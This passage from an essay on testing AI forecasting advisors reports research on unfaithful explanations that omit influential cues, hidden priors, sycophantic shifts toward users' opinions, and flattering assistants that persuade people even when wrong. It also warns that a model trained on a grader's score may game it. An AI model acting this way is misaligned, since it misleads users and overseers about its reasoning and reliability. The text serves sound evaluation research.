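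Other tests check whether an explanation mentions what changed the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) adds one factor to a prompt and counts the explanation as faithful if it mentions the factor when the decision changes and omits it when the decision stays the same. Without the omission requirement, an explanation could pass by listing every fact in the prompt. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a finer test of whether explanations are more likely to mention the factors that shift the model's probabilities most.

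The same paper cites a 2025 study that planted cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". Output from models trained with reinforcement learning was often less likely to mention the influence of such cues, even though these models did better on other measures of faithfulness. A developer who runs only one kind of test could therefore misjudge a model's faithfulness.

A model's background beliefs can also affect its forecast without appearing in its reasons. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gave four AI agents identical data under different labels. For example, the same election results were labelled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed country, and the agents judged whether someone had manipulated the vote. In this task and in two others, on medicine and geopolitics, agents were most likely to say yes when the label made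 that answer fit their prior beliefs. Using prior beliefs isn't always a mistake, as Yang notes, but users may not expect these beliefs to affect the forecast and can't see them.

A base rate gives the advisor a place to state such beliefs. To check whether the advisor uses it, a developer could give it the same delivery records twice, each time under a different country's name. If the forecast changes, the base rate or one of the adjustments should change too.

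### Does the number follow the user's opinion?

A buyer who tells the advisor "I think they'll be late" has given an opinion but no facts. If the advisor then lowers its forecast of on-time delivery from 70% to 55%, it may be telling the buyer what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. But a buyer who has dealt with the supplier for years may know something, so a small drop could be reasonable. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) defines factual sycophancy as moving toward a user's belief further than the belief justifies as evidence. How much weight a user's confidence or claimed expertise deserves depends on the stakes and on the role the system should play.

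In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate the effect of hearing an opinion from the effect of hearing it from the user. They ask for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, then with a prediction from an unnamed person, and then with the same prediction from the user. Suppose an advisor puts the chance of an on-time arrival at 70% with no opinion, 66% after "someone thinks they'll be late" and 55% after "I think they'll be late". The first drop of 4 points could be a response to evidence, but the further 11 points depend on the opinion being the user's. Atwell and colleagues found extra shifts toward the user's view in several models and on three kinds of task, including predicting how conversations would end.

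The comparison isn't perfect, because mentioning an unnamed person's opinion may hint at the user's own, which would make the test understate sycophancy. A real user may also know more than an unnamed person, which would justify some of the extra movement.

Atwell and colleagues also checked how far the models' final probabilities were from what Bayes' rule gives, using the models' own separate estimates of the starting probability and the strength of the evidence. Sycophancy usually increased this error in models that overreacted to evidence. In models that underreacted, it could reduce the error by accident, so a developer who looked only at the error might miss the sycophancy. Training models to give answers consistent with their own estimates reduced both the error and the sycophancy.

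*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) compares a model's answers to users who lean in opposite directions. This comparison is easy to adapt to percentages. If the advisor tells a hopeful buyer 78% and a worried one 60% on the same facts, the 18-point difference comes from the buyer's mood.

The wording of new information can also matter. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how one added sentence changed the probabilities given by 15 model setups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For example, wet ground means it has probably rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely. Probabilities moved in the right direction by 16 to 29 points on average. In 13 of the 15 setups, they moved 2 to 9 points less when the sentence began "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned".

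Discounting hearsay is sensible, but the data can't show whether the models discounted it by the right amount, because people labeled only the direction in which each sentence should move the probability. Jhang also points out that a model that starts at 100% can't go higher. It would pass a test of whether an optimistic user can raise its forecast, however sycophantic it was. The test should therefore use questions for which the model's initial forecast is in the middle of the scale.

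### Are the reasons any good?

Reasons can be consistent with the number and still be poor. To score many of them, a developer could use the 60 patterns from the 2026 tournament study by Karvetski and colleagues, such as confirmation bias or attention to timing. GPT-4o rated each pattern from 0 to 2, and a regression combined the ratings into one score that predicted accuracy.

The researchers compared each forecast's accuracy with the crowd's, since some questions are easier than others. Suppose the median of the preceding forecasts was 60%, a forecaster said 80%, and the event happened. The crowd's Brier score is 0.16 and the forecaster's is 0.04, so the forecaster did better by 0.12.

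| What the score predicted | Correlation, language model's score | Correlation, older text-analysis methods |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single forecast | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| A forecaster's average accuracy over a season | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The second row has higher correlations because luck largely cancels out over many forecasts. The same method, without refitting, gave a correlation of 0.46 for forecasters in a later experiment with different people and questions.

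The score was better at identifying bad forecasts than the best ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by score, those in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by 0.13 on average, and those in the third-lowest by only 0.04. Across the top three groups, accuracy improved by 0.02. A developer could use such a score to flag weak explanations, but not to choose between two good ones. A track record is also a better guide to a forecaster's skill than the score. Accuracy in the previous season had a correlation of 0.70 with accuracy in the current one, compared with 0.55 for the score.

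Language models that grade text tend to favor length and fluency, much as the tournament's readers favored long rationales. Asking a grader about specific patterns, and weighting them by real outcomes, should reduce this problem but may not remove it, because a longer text gives the grader more to find. The rationales that readers had rated averaged 133 words and 13.5 patterns, compared with 60 words and 10.7 patterns in the main sample, but the accompanying forecasts were no more accurate.

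A developer can test a grader by padding a rationale with repetition, or by having a model rewrite a bad argument in polished prose, and checking that the score doesn't rise in either case. Agreement between two graders is weaker evidence. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present, but they could share a bias toward long answers.

The grader in this study saw the question, the forecast and the rationale, but no sources, so it could not have caught an invented fact. The correlations also come from people who weren't writing to please the grader. If a developer trains a model on the score, the model may learn to include the patterns that score well without forecasting any better. The developer should keep at least one grader out of training and continue to compare its scores with outcomes.

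### Do people make better decisions?

Only an experiment with people can show whether a format helps them. The following trial would compare the main formats on delivery cases that the researchers construct so that they know the right probability for each.

The researchers would randomly assign participants to five groups. One would get no advice, and each of the other four would get a recommendation to buy or skip the reserve batch, a percentage, reasons without a number, or a base rate with adjustments. All participants could open a file with the delivery records and news reports for each case, and they would earn more for accurate estimates and good decisions.

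Each participant would see a mix of three types of case. The examples below use the $2,000 reserve batch, which is worth buying if the chance of on-time delivery is below 80%.

| Type of case | Advisor's figure | Right figure | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice | 71% | 71% | Buy the reserve |
| Planted error: the advisor misreads a news report and says a port strike is over | 86% | 71% | Buy the reserve |
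| Private fact: only the participant learns that the strike is over | 71% | 86% | Skip the reserve |

Someone who always follows the advisor gets only the first case right. The trial should also include cases of each type where the right decision is the opposite, so that participants can't do well by always buying.

The researchers would mainly measure how accurate people's final estimates are and how large the losses from their decisions are. They would also measure how well people recover from the planted errors, and compare the weight people give to those errors with the weight they give to sound advice. For groups that don't see a number, the researchers can calculate these weights using the number behind the advice.

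The weight of advice doesn't work for the private-fact cases. Suppose a participant knows that the strike is over and starts from the supplier's record of 80%. The advisor then says 71%, and explains that this allows for the strike and for the early shipment of half the goods. The participant should remove the allowance for the strike, keep the one for the early shipment and settle on 86%. This uses the advice well, but the weight of advice is (86 − 80)/(71 − 80) = −0.67, which would suggest that the participant rejected it.

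The trial would need about 350 planted-error decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in error recovery from 30% to 40%. If each person made five such decisions, each group would need at least 70 people, and more in practice, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

Planted errors can make the results misleading. If they are much more common than the advisor's real errors, the trial will favor formats that make people suspicious, so researchers should reweight the results to match the real error rate. The planted errors should also resemble real ones. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 300 people predict whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with advice from a simulated AI. They chose at random which four cases the AI would get wrong, whereas real systems make more of their mistakes on hard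 cases, where people are less likely to notice them.

Asking participants for a first estimate may also change the result. Half of Spillner and colleagues' participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, which was meant to reduce over-reliance but increased it. Explanations raised reported trust only among participants who had made a prediction first. Chatbot users usually don't make one, so some participants in the trial should see the advice straight away. Without a first estimate, the researchers can't calculate a weight of advice for this group, but they can still compare decision accuracy.

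### Why not just ask people whether they trust the advisor?

Ratings of trust and satisfaction, though easy to collect, are a poor guide to how people use advice. Spillner and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how much people said they trusted the AI and how often they agreed with it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found a larger gap. In one experiment, students discussed five reasoning questions with an assistant and learned the right answer after each conversation. One group's assistant argued for the wrong answer in the first four. These students rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them accepted its answer to the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about.

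Rewarding satisfaction may even encourage the wrong behavior. Across the four experiments in that paper, assistants that flattered people in their first message were more likely to persuade them. This doesn't prove that flattery caused the persuasion, but a developer who trained for high ratings could easily end up with more flattery.

Reliance alone also doesn't show whether trust is justified. A better test gives some people a good advisor and others a poor one, and checks whether people rely more on the good one. In another of the paper's experiments, the assistant was always right or always wrong in the first four conversations, then argued against an answer that participants had confidently got right.

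| | Persuaded by an assistant with a perfect record | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants who did not | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the second row could be due to chance. Without feedback, people didn't learn which assistant to trust. They also tended to trust the assistant from the start and to lose that trust only when they saw it make mistakes, so a short trial without feedback may mostly measure the trust people bring with them.

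These participants had five short conversations in a single session. Someone who uses an advisor for months may learn when to trust it or may stop checking it, and the format could affect which happens. A buyer who receives one 70% forecast a week will need almost two years to collect 100, and even then the on-time rate will have a standard error of 4.6 points. But if the advisor's reason was that the supplier had the parts in stock, the buyer can find out with one phone call that it never did. Reasons may help people learn about an advisor faster than numbers do, provided people keep reading the reasons.

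Researchers could test this by continuing the trial for several months with real forecasts. They could send the outcomes to half of each group and leave the rest to find out for themselves, as most users must. They could also plant errors near the start and the end to see whether people had become better at catching them, and record which sources people opened to see whether they were still checking.
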